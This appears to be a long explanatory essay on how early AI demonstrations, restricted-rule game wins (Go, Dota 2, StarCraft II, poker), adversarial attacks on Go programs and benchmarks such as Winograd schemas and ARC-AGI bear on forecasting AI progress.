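Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29 in 2024. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record to at least 32, Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. The searches used a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006. These ranks are lower bounds because, for example, finding 32 independent points does not rule out a 33rd.

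Three steps in about three months is much faster than one step in 18 years, and further records would not be surprising. But no record can show that ranks have no limit, and the new ones aren't strong evidence against the leading argument that a limit exists. That argument uses a statistical model of elliptic curves, which predicts that only finitely many have a rank above 21, so it allows for exceptions like the record holders. Finding a curve of rank 32 should therefore raise expectations of finding one of rank 33 far more than it changes anyone's view of whether ranks are bounded.

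## Early AI demonstrations in toy worlds, 1954 to 1973

We can judge the first AI demonstrations by what followed them, which we cannot yet do for many of the 2026 results. Between 1954 and 1970, researchers built programs that translated Russian, proved theorems, played chess and answered questions in English. Most worked only in toy worlds, small artificial settings where the builders had planned for almost everything. Several researchers predicted full-strength versions within three to ten years, but they were wrong by decades.

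### The Georgetown–IBM translation trial

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed in Russian sentences and a computer printed them in English. IBM had built the system with linguists from Georgetown University. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a dictionary of 250 entries, which counted word stems and endings separately and gave each at most two English equivalents. Codes attached to the entries triggered six rules, which chose between the equivalents or changed the word order. For example, the stem *ugl-* could mean "coal" or "angle", so the program checked the code on the ending that followed. The ending *-a* gave "angle" and *-ya* gave "coal".

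The rules depended only on neighbouring entries. That was enough because the linguists had also chosen the sentences, a little over 60 in all. Most were about chemistry, such as "Starch is produced out of potatoes". None was a question, contained a negative or joined two clauses. Reporters preferred the 20 or so sentences on other subjects, but Hutchins concludes that those relied on dictionary entries and codes designed specifically for the demonstration.

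Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that computers might be translating in important fields within "five, perhaps three, years". In the *New York Times* article *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, Plumb (1954) saw "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store. Storage was not the main problem, since the computer had room for about a million five-letter words.

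The rules were harder to scale. One newspaper reported an estimate that 100 rules would cover 20,000 words, or 80 times the vocabulary with only 17 times as many rules. But words affect one another's meaning. Winograd's *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (1974) compares "The fish was bought by the cook" with "The fish was bought by the river". The grammar looks the same, but a Japanese translation needs a different construction for each, and choosing the right one requires knowing that rivers don't buy things. A list of 250 words contains about 31,000 pairs and a list of 20,000 about 200 million, and although most pairs cause no trouble, somebody has to find the ones that do.

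The trial was almost no evidence for Dostert's forecast. The linguists had fitted the rules to the sentences, so the trial would have succeeded whether general translation was five years away or fifty. Unseen sentences from a chemistry journal would have made a much better test. A. F. R. Brown, who later worked on French at Georgetown, did something similar. He wrote procedures for one sentence, tried them on another, added whatever was missing and repeated the process. If he had soon needed few additions, that would have been real evidence that a system could scale.

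Georgetown received money for a full-scale project in 1956. After studying the 1954 coding for a few months, the new team abandoned it.

### What ALPAC found

US agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation over the following decade, then asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that none was "in immediate prospect". When Georgetown tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct the output, which took slightly longer and cost more than translating by hand. In one test on physics texts, readers of uncorrected machine output were 21% slower than readers of human translations and scored 29% lower on comprehension.

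The committee printed recent output from four systems next to the 1954 sentences, and the older sentences are easier to read. One of the newer systems printed unresolved alternatives, such as "consideration/investigation" and "region/area". One sentence about radiobiology left the reader with eight such choices, which combine into 1,280 possible sentences.

Hutchins considers the comparison unfair because the 1954 system was a showcase for attracting funds, not a prototype. This is a good defence of the later Georgetown systems, but it also supports the committee's broader point. The committee's chairman, John Pierce, wrote that experiments with miniature models of language had proved "seriously deceptive" because the real problems appear only above a certain size of grammar and dictionary.

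### A chess champion by 1967

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made the most famous forecasts of the period. Simon presented them in a speech on 14 November 1957, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". In the same period, computers would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about programs.

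Eight years later, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, soon to be the field's best-known critic, reviewed the evidence in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He reported that Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had written a program called the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of 52 theorems from a well-known work on logic. Their next program, the General Problem Solver, repeatedly searched for a step that would reduce the difference between the current situation and the goal.

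One problem it solved was the puzzle of three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a boat that holds two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. There are only 32 ways to divide the six people and the boat between the banks, and the rules forbid some of those, so a program could list them all.

In 1956 a chess program at Los Alamos beat a beginner on a reduced, six-by-six board. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program for the full board lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Simon later announced a program that could find brilliant winning combinations, but it considered only attacks in which every move gave check. A player in check usually has very few legal replies, so this restriction removed most of the difficulty.

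### How search grows

A program that considers *b* choices at each turn and looks *d* turns ahead has to examine about b^d lines of play. The rapid growth of this number as *d* increases is called combinatorial explosion. The table compares a restricted game that has three choices per turn with one that has 35, a typical figure for chess. It assumes a computer that examines 1,000 lines a second, which is fast for the 1950s, since the machine used in the translation trial could perform only 2,000 multiplications a second.

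| Turns ahead | Lines with 3 choices | Time | Lines with 35 choices | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.01 seconds | 1,225 | 1.2 seconds |
| 4 | 81 | 0.1 seconds | 1.5 million | 25 minutes |
| 6 | 729 | 0.7 seconds | 1.8 billion | 21 days |
| 8 | 6,561 | 7 seconds | 2.3 trillion | 71 years |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1 minute | 2.8 quadrillion | 87,000 years |

Someone who had tested a program only on the restricted game would see no obstacle to looking ten turns ahead. In the full game, with 35 choices per turn, even a computer 1,000 times as fast can look only about two turns further ahead in the same time, or one more move for each player.

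Programmers therefore tried to make their programs skip unpromising moves. In 1965 Dreyfus observed that every rule of thumb for doing this either discarded some good moves or left the risk that the number of moves to consider would grow explosively. The best programs were still well below master level in 1968, according to AGIRecord, a website that tracks old AI forecasts. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, forty years after the forecast that it would take ten.

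The theorem forecast is harder to date because "important" is vague, though the 2026 results in mathematics certainly satisfy it. An early claim of success resembles the claim that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. A leading researcher praised a geometry program for finding a new proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus looked it up and found that the proof was usually attributed to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD. The theorem, that the angles opposite two equal sides of a triangle are equal, was one of the first in any geometry course.

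### SHRDLU and its blocks

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970, was a much more serious achievement than the translation trial. It held typed conversations about a simulated table of coloured blocks and pyramids, which it could move with a simulated arm. It could work out from the conversation what "it" referred to, explain why it had moved a block, and even answer "Does the shortest thing the tallest pyramid's support supports support anything green?"

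In his 1974 lectures, Winograd explained that systems of this generation handled more of language by restricting conversation to "a very narrow domain". SHRDLU's records of its domain were complete, so if they showed no pyramid in the box, there was none. The records were also never out of date, and "block" never meant a street. A program that talks about a real kitchen cannot rely on any of this. Its builders can't fix the problem by adding a few hundred facts, because nobody knows in advance which facts a conversation will require.

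Winograd acknowledged these limits in *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991). He had worked through the famous sample dialogue "line by line". A new question had "some probability" of getting an answer if it was close to one in the dialogue, but he never tried to make a program that other people could use to move blocks around. He thought the pressure to produce something they could demonstrate had led AI researchers to build "Potemkin villages", which looked impressive but had too little behind them.

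*SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias* argues that SHRDLU really did understand its tiny world, and that after a decade of such rapid progress, optimists were reasonable to expect real intelligence fairly soon. The point about hindsight is fair, since nobody in 1970 could know how the research would turn out. But most of that progress had been in toy worlds, and ALPAC had already warned about miniature models of language in 1966.

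### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, described the common mistake in these forecasts. Researchers had solved many problems in the first years and felt that a working system was close. But in a passage that Dreyfus quotes, Bar-Hillel explained that those problems were "just the simplest ones" and that the "few" remaining were very hard. This mistake, the first-step fallacy, is to treat an early success as a measure of how much of the work is done, when people naturally solve the easiest parts first.

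Dreyfus objected that if any movement towards a goal counts as progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon. The objection is strongest when the method has a limit, as climbing a tree does. In mathematics, the parity problem limits sieve methods in this way, and experts could identify that limit in advance, but nobody had a comparable proof of a limit on what computers could do with language.

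Dreyfus nevertheless argued that some kinds of intelligent behaviour would require "computers of an entirely different sort", because digital ones could not reproduce certain human ways of thinking. For example, a chess player notices that part of the board looks promising before working through any moves. People may play this way, but a program doesn't have to. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books pointed out that a later program, MacHack, had beaten Dreyfus at chess, and added that the old boasts and disappointments were becoming less relevant to AI's prospects.

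Bar-Hillel recognised the fallacy in other people's forecasts but also made an optimistic forecast of his own. In 1959 he cited estimates that a reliable machine for reading printed text was about five years away, but by 1965 there was still no versatile one.

### The Lighthill report

The British government's main funder of university science commissioned a review of AI from James Lighthill, a specialist in fluid dynamics. Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field, McCarthy notes in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and comments from four other scientists.

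Lighthill divided the field into three categories: A was practical automation, C was the use of computers to study the brain, and B was work on robots meant to connect the other two. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, he considered category B a failure. Chess programs were no better than human amateurs, and combinatorial explosion made general methods impractical unless programmers added detailed knowledge about each problem.

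This was a largely sound description of the field in 1973. Lighthill also expected that within 25 years category A would become ordinary engineering, category C would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon category B. The 25 years ended in 1998, a year after Deep Blue's victory, and researchers were still building robots. He had correctly identified an obstacle to the methods of his time, but he treated it as one that any method would face.

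### What arrived, and how

By 2026, language models routinely translate general scientific text and hold conversations on almost any subject, though they still make mistakes. The early forecasters were right that computers could gain these abilities but wrong about when and how.

Few of the successful methods were larger versions of the original programs. Modern translation systems learn from huge collections of text instead of relying on linguists to write codes for each word. Winograd anticipated part of this change in a February 2000 interview, published as *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (Vendelø, 2002). He recalled that when he was a student at the AI laboratory, "nobody there even studied statistics". By 2000, statistical programs were transcribing speech with up to 90% accuracy, although researchers had once argued that this would need full logical understanding. He expected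 processing power to bring more successes of this kind, but he thought the basic science that AI still lacked would come from biology, not from "more computer development".

Chess is closer to what the forecasters had in mind, since Deep Blue also searched ahead through possible moves. It succeeded with specialised hardware and enormous amounts of computation. Both chess and language needed more computing, but with language, researchers also had to change what the computer was doing.

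Victor Yngve, a translation researcher at MIT, made a better forecast than either the optimists or the sceptics. He told ALPAC he was convinced that fully automatic translation would some day be feasible and economical, but that it was "anybody's guess" when researchers would obtain the necessary knowledge. ALPAC was also right that such translation was not close, but did not estimate how many decades it would take.

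These cases make toy demonstrations look worse than they deserve, because people remember the forecasts that failed badly. Dreyfus was looking for signs of stagnation, and he remarked that Bar-Hillel also liked to collect failed predictions. Arthur Samuel's checkers program gets much less attention. It played "a fairly interesting game" in 1955 and, after several improvements, beat a former Connecticut champion. The Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems, and Hao Wang's program later proved all 52 in under five minutes. Playing checkers and proving these theorems were much easier than translation, but early success on them did lead to further success.

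In 1954, Neil Macdonald called the Georgetown translation trial "simply a 'Kitty Hawk' flight", meaning that a vast amount of work remained. His comparison can also be read more optimistically. The Wright brothers' longest flight at Kitty Hawk in December 1903 lasted 59 seconds, and less than 16 years later two pilots flew nonstop across the Atlantic. A forecaster who judges small demonstrations only by Georgetown, the 1957 chess forecast and SHRDLU leaves out the aeroplane, an example of a small demonstration that was followed by rapid progress.

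## Games won under restricted rules

In games, the rules show exactly how the problem was made easier, and match records usually show when a program first won without the restriction. In Go, Dota 2, StarCraft II and poker, the wait ranged from ten months to eight and a half years, much shorter than the forty years chess took after the forecast of 1957. However, the last restriction in Dota 2 was still in place when the project ended.

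### Small boards and head starts in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The official board has 19 lines each way, but beginners often start on one with nine. In August 2009 a program called Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, in an even game on the small board. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014), co-written by two of Fuego's developers, reported that five years later the best programs matched the best human players on the small board but only very strong amateurs on the full one.

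The small board makes the game much easier. There are 6,480 ways to play the first two moves on it and 129,960 on the full board, and the gap keeps widening after that. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that there are about 10^38 possible positions on the small board and 10^172 on the full one.

Programs could beat professionals on the full board only with a head start. A program called Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida in 2013 and Norimoto Yoda in 2014, each time starting with four stones on the board. Its author, Rémi Coulom, guessed in 2014 that winning without a head start might take another ten years, though he said he did not like to make predictions. His guess was more optimistic than that of the *New York Times*, which had suggested in 1997 that it could take a hundred years or more, as Wei recalls in *Notch one more for computers*.

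In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one.

Coulom's forecast was reasonable for the programs he knew. They chose moves by playing out huge numbers of partly random games and counting the wins. This method had brought rapid progress from about 2005, then slower gains. AlphaGo kept a version of this search but added neural networks trained on human games and on games it played against itself. According to Atlas Obscura's *Finally, A Computer Beat a Human Champion in the Game of Go*, one kind of network suggested moves and another judged positions. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, had come closer on the date, predicting in 2007 that a machine would reach the top within ten years, but he wrongly expected random playouts to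 matter little.

### One hero, then seventeen, in Dota 2

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls a hero, a character chosen from more than a hundred. In August 2017 OpenAI's program beat Dendi, a former world champion, in a one-against-one match in which both sides had to play the same hero, Shadow Fiend.

Elon Musk, who had backed OpenAI, called the game "vastly more complex" than chess and Go, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk-backed startup comprehensively defeats world's best Dota 2 gamers*. That may be true of the full game, but it was misleading about the one-against-one version the program had won. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* noted that the character Shadow Fiend rewards precise timing, which suits a machine. OpenAI replied in *More on Dota 2* (2017) that the match had followed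 standard tournament rules for one-against-one play. Both points were correct, but one-against-one play is a small part of Dota 2.

The program was also easier to beat than its record against professionals suggested. OpenAI let visitors to the tournament play it more than 1,000 times, and some won by getting computer-controlled soldiers to chase them around the map while the program's tower slowly fell. The organisers offered 50 prizes for beating it, and players claimed them all that night, according to htxt.

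In *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan (2017) suspected that no great breakthrough was behind the win. He wrote that with one hero, the program had to understand only one character and could use the same strategy for both sides. He was probably right, but the lack of a breakthrough turned out to be a poor reason to expect slow progress. OpenAI had expected the team game to need new algorithms, but found that it mostly needed more computing. A petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day. Training took about 8 petaflop/s-days for the 2017 program and about 800 for the 2019 team program.

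The team program, OpenAI Five, could play 18 heroes by August 2018. Early that month it won two out of three games against a team that included four former professionals. It lost the third after the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for it. OpenAI (2018) reported that the program had estimated its chance of winning that game at 2.9%.

These games gave each hero an indestructible courier to deliver supplies, while the normal game gave each team a single courier that could be killed. The steady supplies let OpenAI Five attack almost constantly. OpenAI removed this advantage before the main tournament later that month, and the program lost both its games, to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming and to a group of Chinese stars. It had trained with a single courier for only six days, but OpenAI doubted in *The International 2018* (2018) that the change had caused the losses.

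On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, OG, by two games to none. It still played with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, which The Register (2019) called a "simpler and more restricted version of the game". *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists other limits. The developers removed items that let a player control several units at once, and hand-written code bought items and controlled the courier.

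The hero limit made the problem much smaller. Two teams can be picked from 17 heroes in about 4.9 million ways, and from 117 heroes in about 22 quadrillion. In 2018 OpenAI Five chose its heroes by estimating its chance of winning in every one of the 11 million match-ups that 18 heroes allow. Nobody could do that with the full pool, which has two billion times as many match-ups.

Training had hardly slowed when OpenAI went from five heroes to 18, so the developers expected to be able to add more. But when they tried pools of up to 25, the program reached only about the 95th percentile of players after several weeks. It was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level in time for the match. OpenAI (2019) thought the problem was solvable but retired the program from competition and never attempted the full pool in public. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement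 Learning* (2020) addressed larger pools in this type of game and named the hero limit as OpenAI Five's major limitation.

### What AlphaStar could see in StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. In December 2018 DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, known as TLO and MaNa, five games to none each. DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), described the matches as free of "any game restrictions".

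But AlphaStar could play only one of the game's three races, against the same race, on one map, and TLO normally played a different race. AlphaStar could also see everything visible to its units across the whole map at once, while a human player sees one screen at a time and has to keep moving the camera. MaNa beat a new version that had to move a camera. The forum report *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) counted this game as one loss in 11, but a reader objected that the record was 10–0 with the wide view and 0–1 with the camera.

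The loss is weaker evidence about the camera's effect than it seems, because the new version had trained for only seven days, about half as long as the versions that beat MaNa. In DeepMind's internal games, versions with the longer training beat those with the shorter training 94% of the time. MaNa had also found a tactic that the program handled badly, and that tactic may have worked against the earlier versions too.

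The argument about speed was harder to settle. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either professional. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, went through the recordings and found that the averages hid an important difference in when the players were fastest. MaNa was fastest early on, when he was flicking between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar was fastest in battle, where every action mattered. In its games against MaNa, AlphaStar exceeded 500 actions a minute for more than five seconds six times. Korzekwa could not confidently find any human who passed about 450 in battle once he discounted repeated clicks and unrelated commands.

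Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, while DeepMind attributed its wins to better decisions. Korzekwa's case is stronger on the December games, because an average action rate cannot rule out short bursts of speed that decided the games. However, he decided himself which moments counted as battle, and he was not an expert player.

DeepMind then removed most of the advantages. By October 2019 AlphaStar played all three races, viewed the map through a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds (each could count as up to three on the game's own meter). It played anonymously online and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with every race. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it was rated above 99.8% of ranked players.

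AlphaStar's October version reached Grandmaster on much fairer terms, but this was a lesser achievement than beating MaNa 5–0, which most Grandmasters could not do. In separate tests, Vinyals and colleagues found that using the camera and stricter speed limits each lowered performance, so the earlier version had benefited from playing without the camera and under looser limits. MaNa said he could still spot some of the October version's weaknesses.

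### Fixed bets and empty seats in poker

Poker players hide their cards, so a program has to bluff and guess. Researchers started with two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of every bet. The University of Alberta's program Polaris narrowly beat a group of professionals at this game in July 2008. In January 2015, researchers at the same university announced Cepheus, a program whose strategy was so close to perfect that a person could play against it for a lifetime without being sure of an advantage.

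That still left the "no-limit" form, in which players can bet any amount they have. With fixed bets, players can face about 10^14 distinct decisions, few enough for a computer to work through, while the no-limit game has more than 10^160. Early no-limit programs treated similar bets as identical, and opponents could exploit this by betting unusual amounts. In spring 2015, a few months after Cepheus, the no-limit program Claudico finished behind four professionals over 80,000 hands. Its successor, Libratus, recalculated its strategy during each hand to account for the exact bets. In January 2017 it decisively beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands.

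In July 2019, two and a half years after Libratus, its developers announced that another program, Pluribus, had beaten professionals at six-player tables. Adding more players had looked like another big step. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, some strategy is guaranteed not to lose on average, whatever the opponent does. There is no such guarantee with six players, so it was unclear what a program should try to compute. This theoretical problem turned out to be much less of an obstacle in practice. Training Pluribus took eight days on one server and would have cost about $150 at cloud prices, with a tiny fraction of the computing Libratus had used.

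### How long each restriction lasted

| Game | Restriction | First notable win | Win without it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 9×9 board | August 2009 | March 2016 | 6 years 7 months |
| Go | Four-stone head start | March 2013 | March 2016 | 3 years |
| Dota 2 | One player a side, one hero | August 2017 | April 2019, with 17 heroes | 20 months |
| Dota 2 | 17 of 117 heroes | April 2019 | Never attempted in public | Unknown |
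| StarCraft II | Wide view, fast bursts, one race, one map | December 2018 | October 2019, at Grandmaster level | 10 months |
| Poker | Two players, fixed bets | July 2008 | January 2017, with two players | 8 years 6 months |
| Poker | Two players, any bets | January 2017 | July 2019, with six players | 2 years 6 months |

Some of these restrictions mattered little, because developers could remove them mainly by training for longer. These included Dota 2's extra couriers and StarCraft's single race. DeepMind had said in January that the same training would work for StarCraft's other races, and by October it had. The small Go board and poker's fixed bets mattered more, because the full games needed better methods. Dota 2's restriction to a single hero falls in between, since it made the game far easier but a hundred times as much computing was enough to remove it.

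These results were hard to predict. Going from two poker players to six looked like a fundamental change, but it took less computing. The program fell behind when the number of heroes rose from 18 to 25, even though that looked like a change only in degree.

The lags also depend on who was working on each game. DeepMind started the AlphaGo project around 2014, so most of the wait in Go passed before a team with its money and neural networks was working on the problem. OpenAI announced that it was retiring its Dota 2 program from competition two days after the program beat the champions. The unknown lag in the table is therefore hardly evidence that the full hero pool was too hard, and the other lags would probably have been different if the companies had chosen other games.

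A base rate drawn from the table would be too optimistic, because people mostly remember the projects that won. The table is more useful as a warning against assuming, as Coulom did in Go, that a win under restricted rules must be many years away from a win under the full rules.

### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

By 2022 the strongest public Go program, KataGo, played far better than any human on the full board. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it. This program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after training with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 72% of games even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

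Even amateurs could beat the attacker at Go. It beat KataGo by getting the program to form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring, and lost a large part of the board. Human experts learned the tactic and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

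KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by adding positions of this kind to its training. The new versions never lost to the original attacker. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, retrained the attacker against a defended version, and its win rate went from zero to 92%. They also tried a defence of their own, in which attacker and defender took turns to improve over nine rounds. These are some of the results, most of them for variants of the ring attack:

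| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, with more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, against a different trick | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, with more positions added | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
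| After nine rounds, against a new attacker | 512 | 81% |

The defences helped somewhat, particularly when KataGo searched more deeply, but none came close to solving the problem. The rows with 512 positions make the attacks look stronger than they would be against KataGo at full power, because both of those attackers did worse against deeper search. Even so, 512 is well above the 64 positions that Tseng and colleagues consider enough for superhuman play.

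The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. Ring attacks beat that as well, so the network's design probably did not cause the weakness. The researchers suspect self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself, because a copy has the same blind spot and so never exploits it.

AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol was therefore good evidence of how well a program could play against strong opponents trying to play well, but much less evidence of how it would do against someone looking for its worst mistake. The same difference appeared when OpenAI let the public play OpenAI Five in April 2019. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, but 29 teams found a way to beat it. Almost half its wins were games that the humans abandoned, and without those its win rate was about 99.0%. AlphaStar's online games did not directly test whether players could find such weaknesses,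 because its opponents did not know they were playing it and could not practise against it.

Poker's simplest form is an exception because it is small enough for researchers to calculate how much a perfect opponent could win. They used that calculation to show that Cepheus was safe. Nobody can do the same for Go, so the only way to find a weakness is to search for it. The tests by Tseng and colleagues covered KataGo versions up to May 2024, so they don't show whether later versions are harder to trick.

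## Simplified benchmarks and their harder successors

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Almost every benchmark is a weakened version of something larger. People want to know whether an AI can do a programmer's job or learn an unfamiliar skill, but testing these directly is slow and expensive, so researchers use short problems that a computer can grade. In Go, anyone can see from the size of the board how the small game differs from the full one. The difference is harder to see in a benchmark because its name usually describes the ability people care about rather than the problems in the test.

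Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its name suggests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, uses intelligence as its example. A model that does well on an intelligence test with high construct validity is in some sense intelligent, but if the validity is low, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading", because models without the ability can score about as well as models with it.

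### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test, named after Terry Winograd, in which each question contains an ambiguous pronoun. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase. Levesque expected that only a program with common sense could answer such questions reliably.

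The best entry in a 2016 competition got 58% right, not far above guessing. By 2019 the language model RoBERTa scored about 90% after training on similar questions. RoBERTa could not hold a conversation or follow instructions, so a high score evidently did not require much common sense.

Word associations were enough to answer some questions. One describes a tree that crashes through a roof and asks what the speaker now has to get repaired. Writers use "repaired" about roofs far more often than about trees, so a program can choose correctly without knowing anything about storms or houses. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues wrote roughly 44,000 new questions and filtered out many with such giveaways. On the filtered test, RoBERTa scored 79% and people scored 94%.

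Models that could converse about almost anything arrived within about four years, so optimism in 2019 would have been right about the direction. But RoBERTa's 90% was a poor reason for it, just as the Georgetown translation trial had been a poor reason for optimism in 1954.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. He wanted to measure how well a system learns something new, so he designed puzzles where memorised facts would help little. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids of coloured squares. The same hidden rule, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

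The second version, from March 2025, keeps the grids but often combines several rules in one puzzle or makes a rule depend on context. The third, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to experiment to work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and then plan how to reach the goal. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this as the first major change of format since 2019.

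| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3, early version | 87.5% | | |
| May 2025 | o3, medium setting | 53.0% | 3.0% | |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | | 37.6% | |
| March 2026 | Leading models | | | Under 1% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

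OpenAI announced the 87.5% score in December 2024. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports the May 2025 scores, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports the March 2026 figure. The later scores come directly from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, except for GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, which Zvi quotes from the foundation in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

### From 87.5% to 3%, and back up

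The o3 that OpenAI released scored 53.0% on the first version of the benchmark at its medium setting and 3.0% on the second. People often describe o3 as falling from 87.5% to 3%, but the fair comparison starts from 53%, because the 87.5% came from a different system. That earlier system, the December version, used an enormous amount of computing, and OpenAI had trained it on public puzzles from the same benchmark.

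o3's score collapsed to 3.0% on the second version of the benchmark. *ARC-AGI-2* treats anything below 5% as noise, so that score was indistinguishable from failure. A smaller model, o3-mini, also got 3.0%, although it had trailed o3 by more than 18 points on the first version. Much of what gave o3 its lead on the old puzzles did not help it on the new ones.

The starting score was low partly because of how the designers chose the tasks. They aim for each version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", and would have had little reason to release a second version that o3 could solve. The 3% was therefore good evidence that the earlier scores had overstated the models' general ability to learn, but poor evidence about how long the new puzzles would stay hard for AI. A test on which every model scores near zero cannot show how close any of them is to solving it.

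Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly. OpenAI's o3 scored 3%, ARC Prize reported 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, and by June 2026, about 13 months after o3's result, Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2%. In March 2026, three months after the Opus 4.5 result, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC series, still put language models below 20% on ARC-AGI-2.

Scores rose faster on the third version. Leading models scored under 1% in March 2026, when *ARC-AGI-3* described the benchmark as the only general test of its kind that AI had not largely solved. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup.

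Companies may have closed these gaps by building models that learn better, by training them on material that resembles the tests, or both. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that even a carefully made set of fixed puzzles becomes vulnerable as developers produce training data aimed at it. The results ARC Prize lists for two models from autumn 2026 fit that warning. Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored close together on the second version, at 81.7% and 83.9%, but scored 2.6% and 72.4% on the third. The list does not give the setup for each score, so differences in setup may explain part of the gap. Even so, no one could have told from a score in the eighties on the puzzles whether a model could play the games.

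According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, LeGris and colleagues found that the puzzles that are hard for people are not generally the ones that are hard for AI. Forecasters therefore also can't use how hard the remaining tasks feel to people to predict the order in which AI will solve them.

### What the adapted setup changes

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It controls what the model sees, which tools it has and what it remembers between moves. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model scores 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

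The standard harness is the same for every company. It lets the model write notes to itself and carry them forward, but discards the rest of the model's reasoning between requests. The adapted harness uses memory features built by the model's developer, which keep the hidden reasoning from earlier moves and compress older material when the record gets too long.

Extra reasoning also raised Astra's score much more with the standard harness than with the adapted one. With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% on its low reasoning setting and 62.7% on its highest. With the adapted one, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% on every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. On games it solved with both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens with the adapted one. A likely explanation is that, with the standard harness, Astra spent much of its effort working out again things it had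 already figured out.

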